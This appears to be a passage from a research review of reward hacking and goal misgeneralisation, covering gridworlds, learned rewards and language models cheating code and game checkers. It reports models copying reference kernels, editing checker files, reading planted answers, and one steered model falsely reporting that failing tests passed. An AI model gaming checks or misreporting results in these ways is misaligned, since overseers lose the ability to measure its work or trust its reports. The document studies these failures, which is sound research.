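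The sharp drops matter most for a designer because results from smaller networks give little warning of them. The correlation between the designed and true rewards also gives little warning, because in most of the environments the two rose and fell together across an agent's runs, even where hacking later occurred. This correlation was somewhat weaker for fully trained agents than for agents early in training, so checking it early would make a reward look safer than it is.

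Of the nine results, the car stuck on the ramp is a more convincing failure than the insulin or pandemic results. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced patients' risk of dangerously low blood sugar, as the designed reward was meant to do, but used more insulin. This outcome counts as worse only because the researchers defined the true reward as cost, at 1,350 dollars per emergency visit and 0.32 dollars per unit of insulin. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. That policy fails only if early restrictions are politically damaging.

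"Five of nine" also doesn't estimate how often designers' rewards will fail, since the researchers chose the faults. A stronger learner can even get better results from a wrong reward, as happened with the Riverraid agents that were penalized for shooting. Agents with larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points while hardly shooting, though some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level and collected reward for staying alive.

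### What newer experiments add

Recent work supports the finding that hacking can begin abruptly. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that, in its environment, language models visibly hacked the reward only above a certain size, and only once they could also predict what the flawed evaluator would accept. *SimHack* (2026) measured the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts hacked the reward. Models that hacked more before training sometimes reached that point much later than models that had hardly hacked at all, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different training recipes. Testing only the starting model would therefore miss much of the risk.

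Stronger learners do not always do worse. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents visible tests and kept other tests hidden. Weak and strong models alike passed nearly all the visible tests. The stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden tests, though every model still did worse on them. However, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on flawed rewards in text versions of small grid worlds, and training widened the gap between the visible reward and a hidden one at every model size.

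These results are compatible because a "stronger" model can be one that is better at the task itself or one that more training has fitted more closely to the flawed reward. A good program passes the visible tests as well as a fake one does, so a capable coder has little to gain from cheating. In the traffic task, the average speed of the surrounding cars was higher when a car stopped than when it merged properly, so skill at merging did not remove the incentive to stop.

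*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested this more directly, with small language models that went back to hacking after first solving problems honestly. On easier problems, one model stayed honest, while another that solved fewer of them still relapsed. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, without making the problems harder. The lower the limit, the sooner both models relapsed. So a harder environment can expose a flaw in a reward just by making honest success rare, and a weaker learner is then more likely to exploit that flaw.

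The effect of longer training also varies between environments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) learned corrections for flawed rewards, then trained new agents on the corrected rewards for longer than during the repair. Performance improved in a pandemic simulation and deteriorated in a glucose simulation. The paper advises training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair, so even a repaired reward may be fitted to one length of training.

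### An experiment for a new case

A learner too weak to learn well from a sound reward can behave the same way as one strong enough to exploit a bad reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, has an example in which agents end up in a pit. If falling in earns a reward of 20, value iteration shows that the pit is the optimal choice, and Q-learning chose it in all ten runs. If the reward is below about 7.8, the pit is not optimal, but agents may still end up there because they have learned badly. The tool's creators at first mistook a learning failure of this kind for reward hacking.

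For tasks too large for value iteration, the most useful experiment is to hold the harder environment fixed, strengthen the learner in stages, and plot the designed reward and the task metric together.

| Designed reward | Task metric | Likely cause of the poor behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The weaker learner had not learned enough |
| Rises | Falls | The reward favours the wrong behaviour |
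| Falls | Falls | The new learner is badly matched to the reward, or badly tuned |

If the designed reward stays level while the metric falls, as it did when Pan and colleagues gave the car finer control, the reward probably doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad, and more training won't fix that. Repeating the whole series in the easy environment then shows whether the harder one contributed to the failure, because a reward that also fails in the easy environment with a strong learner was never safe.

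The stages also need to include large enough networks, since a sharp drop may occur just beyond the largest one tested. A designer who has a policy that does the task, even a clumsy hand-written one, can avoid part of this problem by training the agent further from that policy on the designed reward. If the agent stops doing the task while its designed reward rises, the reward is at fault. If it keeps doing the task and earns more designed reward than agents trained from scratch, those agents failed because they hadn't learned well enough.

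## Simulations with learned rewards and learned goals

P23 and the designers of the driving rewards chose their numbers by hand. A program can instead choose them by fitting a reward function, usually a neural network, to transitions labelled with the right reward, to an expert's demonstrations, or to people's choices between pairs of clips. Nobody then has to guess how large a bonus should be, but the data come from a particular environment and provide little information about what the function should return anywhere else.

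### A reward for the goal's absence

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tested reward learning under very favourable conditions. They recorded an expert policy's play, labelled each transition with the true reward, and trained a network to predict the label. The labels contained no human error, and the network did not have to infer the reward from behaviour.

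In their first gridworld, the goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise. The network receives an image from before each step and another from after it. Computing the true reward requires both, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent now covers it. But when the researchers measured how much each pixel affected the output, almost all the influence came from the second image. They guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, which gives 0 if a goal is visible after the step and 1 if none is.

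That rule works in training because the goal disappears from view exactly when the agent stands on it. To test their guess, they constructed transitions that the game would never produce:

| Constructed transition | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent reaches one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | Negative |

They then trained agents in a new version of the gridworld with a goal in both corners. The learned reward gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else, yet agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. This is probably because the learned reward falls as more goals become visible, so an agent still gets more reward for covering one goal than for covering none. Michaud and colleagues describe a change that would make agents trained on the learned reward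 fail, an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it, but they didn't test it. Their results show that a learned reward can depend on a spurious feature, one that predicts the reward in training without being the reason for it, but they don't show an agent failing as a result.

Their Atari results are also less clear than they first appear. In Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the score display, and its output became much noisier when they removed the display. Agents trained on the learned reward then scored 540 instead of 712. But agents trained on the true reward dropped further, from 1,746 to 934, so removing the display hurt agents trained on either reward. The larger loss occurred even with the display in place, when agents trained on the learned reward scored only about 40 per cent as much as those trained on the true reward, in both Seaquest and Breakout. Part of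 the reason may be that an expert rarely visits the situations a beginner gets into.

### Training a second agent on the same reward

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by how well the agent trained alongside it performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the finished reward could also train a new agent. First, an agent called the sampler produced clips of behaviour. A synthetic labeller picked the better clip in each pair using the true reward, with some random error, and a program adjusted the learned reward to fit these choices. The sampler then trained on the updated reward and produced more clips. At the end, the researchers froze the learned reward and used it to train a new agent, the relearner, from scratch in the same environment. A relearning failure occurs when the sampler does well and the relearner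 does badly.

One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forward and loses reward for effort. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, but the sampler's total training ranged from one million to eight million steps. For each amount of training, McKinney and colleagues learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. Training the sampler for longer produced better samplers but worse relearners.

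They suspect the choice of clips is the problem. A well-trained sampler mostly produces clips of good running, so the reward is trained on little data from the stages between flailing and running, which an untrained policy has to pass through. If so, this may be a learning failure. Training the sampler's own policy further on the frozen reward would help settle this.

A second test shows more clearly whether the learned reward is at fault. In a 20 × 20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap, the agent gets reward for staying in the inner half. The researchers computed a near-optimal policy for each learned reward directly, so poor results mean the reward is invalid. When the reward was a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When it was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as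 well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same in both cases, so the usual evaluation would have missed the difference.

The samplers had seldom gone into the outer half, so the networks' values there were mostly guesses, and an optimal policy goes wherever the value is highest. A calculation with invented numbers shows why averaging helps. Suppose the inner squares have a value of 10, and a network's values for 200 unseen squares vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 4. The highest of the 200 will be about 11 on average, which is enough to make the agent go outside. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces it to about 5. With 2,000 unseen squares, the figures are about 14 and 6, so a larger environment makes a false maximum more likely, though the effect grows slowly. But networks trained on the same clips probably share some errors, which averaging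 can't remove.

Longer sampler training does not always harm relearners. In a 10 × 10 grid with a reward in one corner, it did no clear damage, even though the learned reward moved further from the true one by a standard measure of distance. McKinney and colleagues warn that remedies from small experiments may not work on larger problems.

More recent experiments also find that the result depends on what the data covered. In one comparison, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze a learned reward after an initial phase and kept training the policy on it. This worked where the reward already captured the true objective, but in other environments, such as a gridworld that penalises a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present, the agent hacked the reward and its performance collapsed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate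 Reward Hacking* keeps the designer's handwritten reward and learns only a correction from people's comparisons. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this did better than learning a reward from scratch and needed far fewer comparisons.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Skalse and colleagues proved that demonstrations from one environment generally don't determine which reward is right in another. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) avoids part of this problem by making the reward depend only on the current state.

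Without the restriction, the method learns how good each action is compared with the best one available in the training environment. If the way through a maze is on the left, moving left gets a high reward. Moving left still gets a high reward after someone blocks that route and opens one on the right.

The method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and rewards the agent for steps that look like the expert's. The two take turns improving. The classifier's score for a step from $s$ to $s'$ uses

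$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping. They can absorb guidance specific to the training maze, which leaves $g$ with the reward for the state itself. After training, the designer discards $h$ and trains new agents on $g$.

To see why $g$ can be trusted, suppose the true reward $r$ and the learned reward $r'$ both depend only on the state and explain the expert's behaviour equally well. Then for some function $f$ and every action,

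$$r'(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')] - f(s)$$

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. If moves are deterministic and two actions lead from $s$ to different states, $f$ must be equal in those two states. Fu and colleagues call such states linked, and they require a chain of links between any two states. Then $f$ is the same everywhere, so $r'$ equals $r$ plus a constant.

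This condition can fail in ordinary environments. On a chessboard where the agent has to move one square sideways, up or down at every step, every move from a white square lands on a black one, and vice versa. Squares are then linked only to others of the same colour, so the learned reward might include a bonus for standing on black. In training, the bonus is harmless because the agent must alternate colours. In a new environment where it can stand still, the agent could stop on a black square and collect the bonus forever. Letting the agent stand still during the demonstrations would have removed the ambiguity.

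Random moves cause another difficulty, because only the averages of $f$ have to be equal. The actions must differ enough in their effects. If they all had the same random effect, an observer could learn nothing about the reward from the expert's behaviour, even with every state linked. The true reward must also depend only on the state, so it cannot include a penalty for the agent's effort.

Fu and colleagues tested the transfer of learned rewards in three settings. In small random environments, a reward that depended only on the state matched the true one and gave optimal behaviour under new dynamics, while a reward that also depended on the action did little better than a random policy. In a maze where the opening moved from left to right, only the version of their method with a state-only reward reliably produced agents that reached the goal. In the hardest test, the expert was a four-legged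 robot, and the new agent had to run with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. Trained on the state-only reward, it turned round and crawled on its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with −59 for copying the original policy, about −44 for an older method, and 316 for an agent trained on the true reward.

The restriction also lowers performance when the environment stays the same. On an unmodified HalfCheetah, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version that could use actions.

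Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) report in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that later studies found poor transfer in some settings. They argue that large environments usually meet a suitable condition for transfer and that the training algorithm causes the poor transfer. They recommend PPO for learning the reward and soft actor-critic for training the new agent. Their main argument treats transition probabilities as random draws in which any state can lead to any other. This describes a maze poorly, though they extend the argument to cases where the locations of some obstacles are known.

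Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more cautious guarantee. With demonstrations from one expert, they guarantee transfer only for small changes in the dynamics, but demonstrations from two experts in sufficiently different environments can be enough to guarantee it for any change in the dynamics. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, actively choose the environments so that fewer demonstrations are needed. Changing the discount factor can also break transfer. Skalse and Abate prove that many kinds of behaviour leave the reward too ambiguous to guarantee the right policy when the discount factor changes even slightly.

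### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation can produce similar behaviour even though the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which it starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the coin was in a random place, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end.

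Counting the coins an agent collects can make this failure look like partial success, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 56 per cent for a baseline agent used to measure how often such accidents happen.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. When they made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. Anyone predicting the agent's behaviour from those estimates would have expected it to stop there.

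Another of their environments more closely resembles the subgoal bonuses that designers write by hand. The agent gets a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

If a designer had instead added a large bonus for each key, the agent would also collect useless keys. Its training reward would then be high, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent loses discounted reward with every detour.

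The remedies differ too. The designer has to remove or reduce the bonus, since more training on levels full of keys would only make the agent better at collecting them. In CoinRun, changing the reward doesn't help. If the coin always lies at the end of the level, the agent is rewarded for running there whether the coin is worth 10 points or 100. It needs training levels where the coin is somewhere else. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

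Training can leave the intended goal ambiguous unless the designer includes levels where the possible goals require different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, but nothing in its training had specified whether colour or shape mattered.

A learned reward can have the same ambiguity. If a network learns the reward from clips in which the coin is always at the end, the end wall predicts the reward just as well as the coin does. An agent that perfectly maximised this reward would also run past a coin in the middle. The reward itself is wrong in the new levels, so the network has to be trained on more varied clips. Training the agent on more varied levels with the reward frozen wouldn't help.

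### Choosing levels that expose the wrong goal

Two per cent of training levels was enough to correct the wrong goal in CoinRun, but Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that the share needed varies. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. If the wrong goal leads to bad behaviour in only 1 per cent of training levels, pursuing it lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may therefore never correct it.

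They propose choosing levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in exactly the levels that expose that goal, so the method selects those levels more often. If training brings regret below some small amount in every level, the agent's average return on any mixture of those levels is within that amount of the best possible, even if some of the levels were rare at first.

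Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three gridworlds. In one, a mouse trained in mazes that usually had cheese in the top left corner. When levels were sampled at random, the cheese had to be elsewhere in about 10 per cent of them before the mouse reliably went to it. Choosing levels by regret reduced this to 1 per cent or less. Random sampling also needed about 10 per cent of levels to expose the wrong goal in a version of the keys and chests task, but only 1 per cent in the third gridworld, where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The strongest method, which also edits levels to create similar ones, worked in all three gridworlds even when only one level in 100,000 exposed the wrong goal.

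That result relied on knowing the best possible return in each level, which the researchers computed with a graph algorithm. A more practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level so far. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than random sampling on keys and chests. It had trouble with levels that had few chests, because high returns there are hard to reach by chance, so it underestimated the best return and therefore the regret.

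It also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. P23's reward favours staying at the water when the food is far away, so an agent that commutes between the two has regret in the hardest layouts. Choosing levels by regret would make matters worse, because the method would keep selecting those layouts until the agent stopped going to the food.

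## Language models on harder tasks

When developers train a language model to write code or solve mathematics problems, the reward often comes from a program that runs a test suite, compares the final answer with a stored one or reads off a game score. Developers usually use the same program for easy and hard problems. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, such programs score the outcome and ignore the steps that led to it, so an answer that passes by a trick earns as much as one that solves the problem.

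Passing the checker without doing the task is a form of specification gaming. Most papers on language models call it reward hacking, and some also call it cheating. A loophole in a checker usually exists on easy problems too. Difficulty changes how often an honest attempt passes, which affects how strongly training rewards cheating.

### How one cheat can dominate an update

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same problem and scores each answer against the others. If answer $i$ gets reward $r_i$ and $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of rewards for the whole group, its advantage is

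$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

| Group of eight answers | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
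|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six honest successes, one cheat, one failure | 0.875 | 0.331 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| One cheat, seven failures | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |

The cheat earns a reward of 1 in both groups, but its advantage is seven times as large in the second. In the first group, the cheat and the six honest successes each have an advantage of 0.38, so training reinforces honest work six times as strongly as cheating. In the second group, training reinforces only the cheat.

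The standard deviation is the same in both groups, so the sevenfold difference comes from subtracting the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation matters when passes become rarer still. If a share $p$ of the answers pass, each pass has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Without the division, the advantage could never exceed 1. For example, a single pass among sixteen answers has an advantage of 3.87 with the division.

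If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the mean, so a hard problem has no effect on training until some answer passes. If only one passes, it gets an advantage of 2.65 whether it is an honest success or a cheat. If each answer has probability $h$ of being an honest success and $c$ of being a successful cheat, cheats receive on average a share $c/(c+h)$ of the positive advantage. When $c$ is 1 per cent, that share is about 1 per cent if the model solves three quarters of its problems honestly, and 91 per cent if it solves one in a thousand honestly.

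### Training a model to write GPU kernels

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, ran into this problem when they trained models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics chip. In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters often submitted the reference implementation instead of writing a kernel. In their view, models typically cheat when a task is too hard for them. If the model can't write a correct kernel, the cheats are probably the only answers with a positive reward, and the normalised advantage reinforces them disproportionately.

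Their reward favoured cheating in another way. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speed relative to the reference, so a copy of the reference would earn about 1.3, while an honest kernel that runs half as fast would earn 0.8. In a group with one of each and six failures, the copy's advantage is 2.2 and the honest kernel's is 1.1. Only a kernel faster than the reference would beat the copy, and a model that is still a beginner is unlikely to write one.

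Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, but it also exploited the reward. On tasks that combined several operations, it rewrote the simple ones and used the existing library for the computationally heavy one. They then added a stricter check that gave no reward to any answer that used the library's operations.

Training only on easy tasks didn't solve the problem either. The reward of a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way soon stopped rising. Giving extra reward for kernels that merely compiled or ran taught the model to write kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct, much as the thirst bonus leads to drinking without eating.

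This is practical experience, not a controlled test. Baronio and colleagues don't report how often each model cheated, and they changed the model while the tasks stayed much the same. But their explanation fits both the arithmetic and the results of *From Rebound to Remedy*, in which models relapsed into cheating sooner when fewer correct solutions counted towards each update.

### Harder games with the same shortcut

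Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied difficulty directly. They gave language models text versions of well-known games and access to a small set of files. In some files they planted shortcuts, such as the answer to the puzzle or a copy of the game's code with an exploitable bug. Because they had planted the shortcuts themselves, a program could record each use without anyone having to judge whether a model had cheated.

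For the experiment on difficulty, they used three games at five levels each.

| Game | What made it harder | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle (guess a five-letter word) | Fewer guesses | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi (move a stack of disks between pegs) | More disks | 3 | 7 |
| 15-Puzzle (slide tiles into order) | More random moves to shuffle the board | 5 | 50 |

Five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5-Codex and Qwen3.6-Plus) played each game ten times at each level. For most combinations of model and game, the cheating rate rose steadily with difficulty.

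In Tower of Hanoi, exploiting the planted bug saves more moves as disks are added. Normally a player may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, and $n$ disks take at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The bug removed this restriction, which cuts the minimum to $2n - 1$. That saves 2 moves with three disks (5 instead of 7) and 114 with seven (13 instead of 127). The models could also look through files for a planted answer, which, according to their instructions, did not use up turns.

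With only ten runs, the standard error for a model that cheats half the time is 16 percentage points, so a steady rise for any single model in a single game could be partly luck. The agreement across most of the fifteen combinations is stronger evidence. A harder Tower of Hanoi also takes more turns, which gives a model more chances to come across the shortcut. But a harder game of Wordle is shorter, so extra time could not explain a rise there.

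Not all of this behaviour is clearly cheating. In Wordle, for example, the usual instructions didn't forbid reading other files, and Roth and colleagues accept that a model may open one out of curiosity. Explicitly forbidding cheating made it less common in all five models but did not stop it. Telling the models that their existence depended on winning had little effect, and Claude and Gemini cheated somewhat less under that kind of pressure. Threatening instructions therefore did not have the same effect as harder games.

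Roth and colleagues tested models that developers had already trained and did no further training, so their results don't test the group-advantage mechanism. The closest they came to studying learning was a run of ten Wordle games in which the model kept its memory of earlier games. Models often needed several games to find the shortcut, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A shortcut found in a hard game might therefore carry over to easier ones later in the same session.

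### A harder test set with less cheating

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) did train their models, and got what looks like the opposite result. The model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both its solution file and the file that checks the solution. The checker's output is the training reward. The researchers also computed whether the arithmetic was right, without showing the model the result, so they could measure cheating exactly.

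Two of the eight models trained this way directly learned to cheat. The researchers then repeated the training, but first had models imitate about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2 per cent of these solutions were cheats, which o4-mini had produced when it couldn't find a correct answer. After this imitation step, several models that had not cheated before learned to do so, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, was cheating more than 96 per cent of the time by the end of training.

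In two of the models, cheating began as honest performance levelled off, which fits the idea that cheating takes over when honest success stops increasing. In two others, honest performance fell as cheating rose, so these models stopped producing honest solutions they had been able to find.

The group calculation can also account for that if cheating is more reliable than honest work. Suppose a group of eight answers contains four cheats, which all pass, and four honest attempts, two of which pass. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. The cheats average 0.58 and the honest attempts average −0.58, so training discourages honest attempts even though half of them succeed. If all four honest attempts had passed, every advantage would be zero and training would have favoured neither approach.

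Khalifa and colleagues next tested three of the trained models on two standard sets of programming problems, the fairly easy HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, and the other tests were hidden. GPT-5-nano judged which solutions cheated, for instance by returning the expected outputs of the visible tests without computing anything. Its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

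| Model after training | Cheating rate on HumanEval | Cheating rate on LeetCodeDataset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

All three cheated less on the harder set. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the harder problems also made cheating harder to carry out successfully.

The cheating rate is the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests, which is $c/(c+h)$ from the group calculation. If harder problems only reduced honest success, this share would rise. Instead it fell from 38 to 14 per cent, so successful cheats must have declined by a factor nearly four times as large as other passing solutions did. If the other passing solutions halved, for example, successful cheats must have dropped to about an eighth of their former number.

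The explanation is still a guess, because the two sets differ in more than difficulty and Khalifa and colleagues did not compare easy and hard problems within either set.

### The shortcut's difficulty matters too

The two results are compatible if cheating depends on how hard the shortcut is compared with the task. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that models cheat when exploiting a loophole is easier than solving the problem, and use it to detect cheating that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. Their method cuts the reasoning short at various points, forces the model to answer, and measures how early it can give an answer that earns the reward. A cheating model can usually give one almost from the start.

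Wang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems where they had leaked the answer into the question. It detected cheating almost perfectly by the end of training, and did much better than a second language model that read the full reasoning. This supports the claim that cheating takes less work. It doesn't show that cheating rises with difficulty, because they trained only on problems they considered hard, to help the models find the loopholes.

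Roth and colleagues ran a more direct test. They kept the game, Wordle, the same and hid the answer in six places, each harder to reach than the last, from a location named in the instructions to an encrypted file among many decoys. Each of the five models played thirty times with the answer in each place. Three models cheated less often as the answer became harder to reach. The other two cheated every time they were told where it was and never otherwise.

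| Comparison | Honest route | Shortcut | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues, harder games | Harder | Unchanged | Rose for most models |
| Roth and colleagues, better-hidden answers | Unchanged | Harder | Fell |
| Khalifa and colleagues, harder problem set | Harder | Probably harder too | Fell |

The third row rests on inference, since nobody measured how difficult cheating was on the two problem sets. This risks circular reasoning, because any fall in cheating can be explained by saying that the shortcut must have become harder. To avoid this, researchers could measure how often a model succeeds with no shortcut available and how often it succeeds when told to take the shortcut. They could then vary the difficulty of the problems and of the shortcut in the same experiment, and see whether the gap between the two predicts the cheating rate. Roth and colleagues varied both,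 but in separate experiments.

Relative ease also explains differences between models poorly, although difficulty seems a better guide to when a given model will cheat. If relative ease were the main factor, models that are worse at the games should cheat more. Across the twelve models in Roth and colleagues' main comparison, those that won more of their honest games read the planted answers slightly more often, but the correlation of about 0.4 could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4-mini won only 34 per cent of its honest games and never read a planted answer, while Grok 4.1 Fast won 66 per cent and read one in 56 per cent of its runs. A more capable model may be better at finding shortcuts, and developers also differ in how they train models to behave.

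### Internal signals that a task is going badly

Difficulty can also appear during a single run, as failed attempts accumulate. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of this in three models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Each model wrote short stories in which an everyday task, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, was going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The researchers used the average difference in activations between the two kinds of story to define a direction they call "task badness".

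They checked the measure by telling the models that a fix had failed its tests for the $N$th time. The signal rose with $N$ up to about ten failures, but hardly changed when they raised another number in the same message, the duration of the test run.

The models then attempted programming tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass. In Qwen3.6-27B, the signal rose from 3.8 to 6.1 per cent of the overall size of the activations in the ten turns before a cheat, while it barely changed in runs without one. Only the rise was informative, because nearly three quarters of the runs without cheating reached, at some point, the level at which other runs cheated.

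These tasks were impossible to solve honestly from the first turn, but the models usually tried honest fixes for a while before they cheated. The relative ease of cheating, as an outside observer would measure it, can't explain when they started, because it stayed the same during the run while the model's record of failures grew.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested whether the signal affects behaviour by adding or subtracting the direction while Qwen worked. Subtracting a moderate amount reduced cheating from 97 to 39 per cent of runs on one task, and adding the same amount raised it from 41 to 87 per cent on another. At these strengths, Qwen still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, and the main change was how long it kept trying honest fixes. Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs Qwen repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

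The evidence from the other two models is weaker. In Gemma-4-31B, the signal rose less before the model cheated on the contradictory tests, and changing the signal made no difference on another task, where the instructions left it unclear whether the shortcut was allowed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was as high when the model failed honestly as when it cheated, although subtracting it still reduced cheating. The experiments used only one or two tasks per model, and the changes to the signal that had an effect in Qwen were about ten times as large as the natural rise, so the signal probably accounts for only part of the cheating that occurs when it isn't altered.

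### Checkers at the hard end

All of these experiments rely on someone being able to tell cheating from real success. Two cases from 2026 show how much harder this becomes on the most difficult problems.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how it scored the runs with cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the estimates for the two extremes, and R&D World reports a third.

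| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Long tasks largely determine where a strong model's success rate drops to half, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The interval is very wide because discarding the runs with cheating also removed the data for several long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. The published estimates show that a few doubtful passes on the hardest tasks can change the conclusion about what a model can do. They are weak evidence about how difficulty relates to cheating, because they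 don't show whether the model cheated more often on longer tasks.

In the second case, the checker instead rejects good work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with tests that the model can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, for example because they require details that the problem description never mentions.

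The 59 per cent figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because a model often failed them, and a broken test makes any problem look hard, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark may be lower. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which would be 16 per cent of the benchmark if the 362 unaudited problems were all sound.

The same selection gets stronger as models improve. Suppose a better model solves half of the 56 audited problems that have no such flaw, but still fails the 82 flawed ones. Flawed problems then make up 75 per cent of the failures, up from 59 per cent. A developer who looks for hard problems by collecting the ones a model fails will therefore also collect problems that the checker grades wrongly. Replacing the benchmark does not necessarily solve this. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation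 flaws* reports that a later audit found serious faults in about 30 per cent of 731 tasks in the benchmark OpenAI had recommended instead.

If developers trained a model on such problems, a group of eight attempts might contain seven correct solutions that a broken test rejects and one cheat that passes. The group calculation would give the cheat an advantage of 2.65 and each correct solution −0.38, so training would discourage correct work. Extra ability at the task wouldn't help, because correct solutions would still fail the test.

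### What this shares with the gridworlds

In both settings, making the task harder increases the effort the intended behavior takes but leaves the effort for the unintended one about the same. Under P23's reward, walking to the food yields less reward per step as the distance grows, while the reward for staying at the water doesn't change. In Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed to solve the puzzle, but reading the planted answer takes no more effort.

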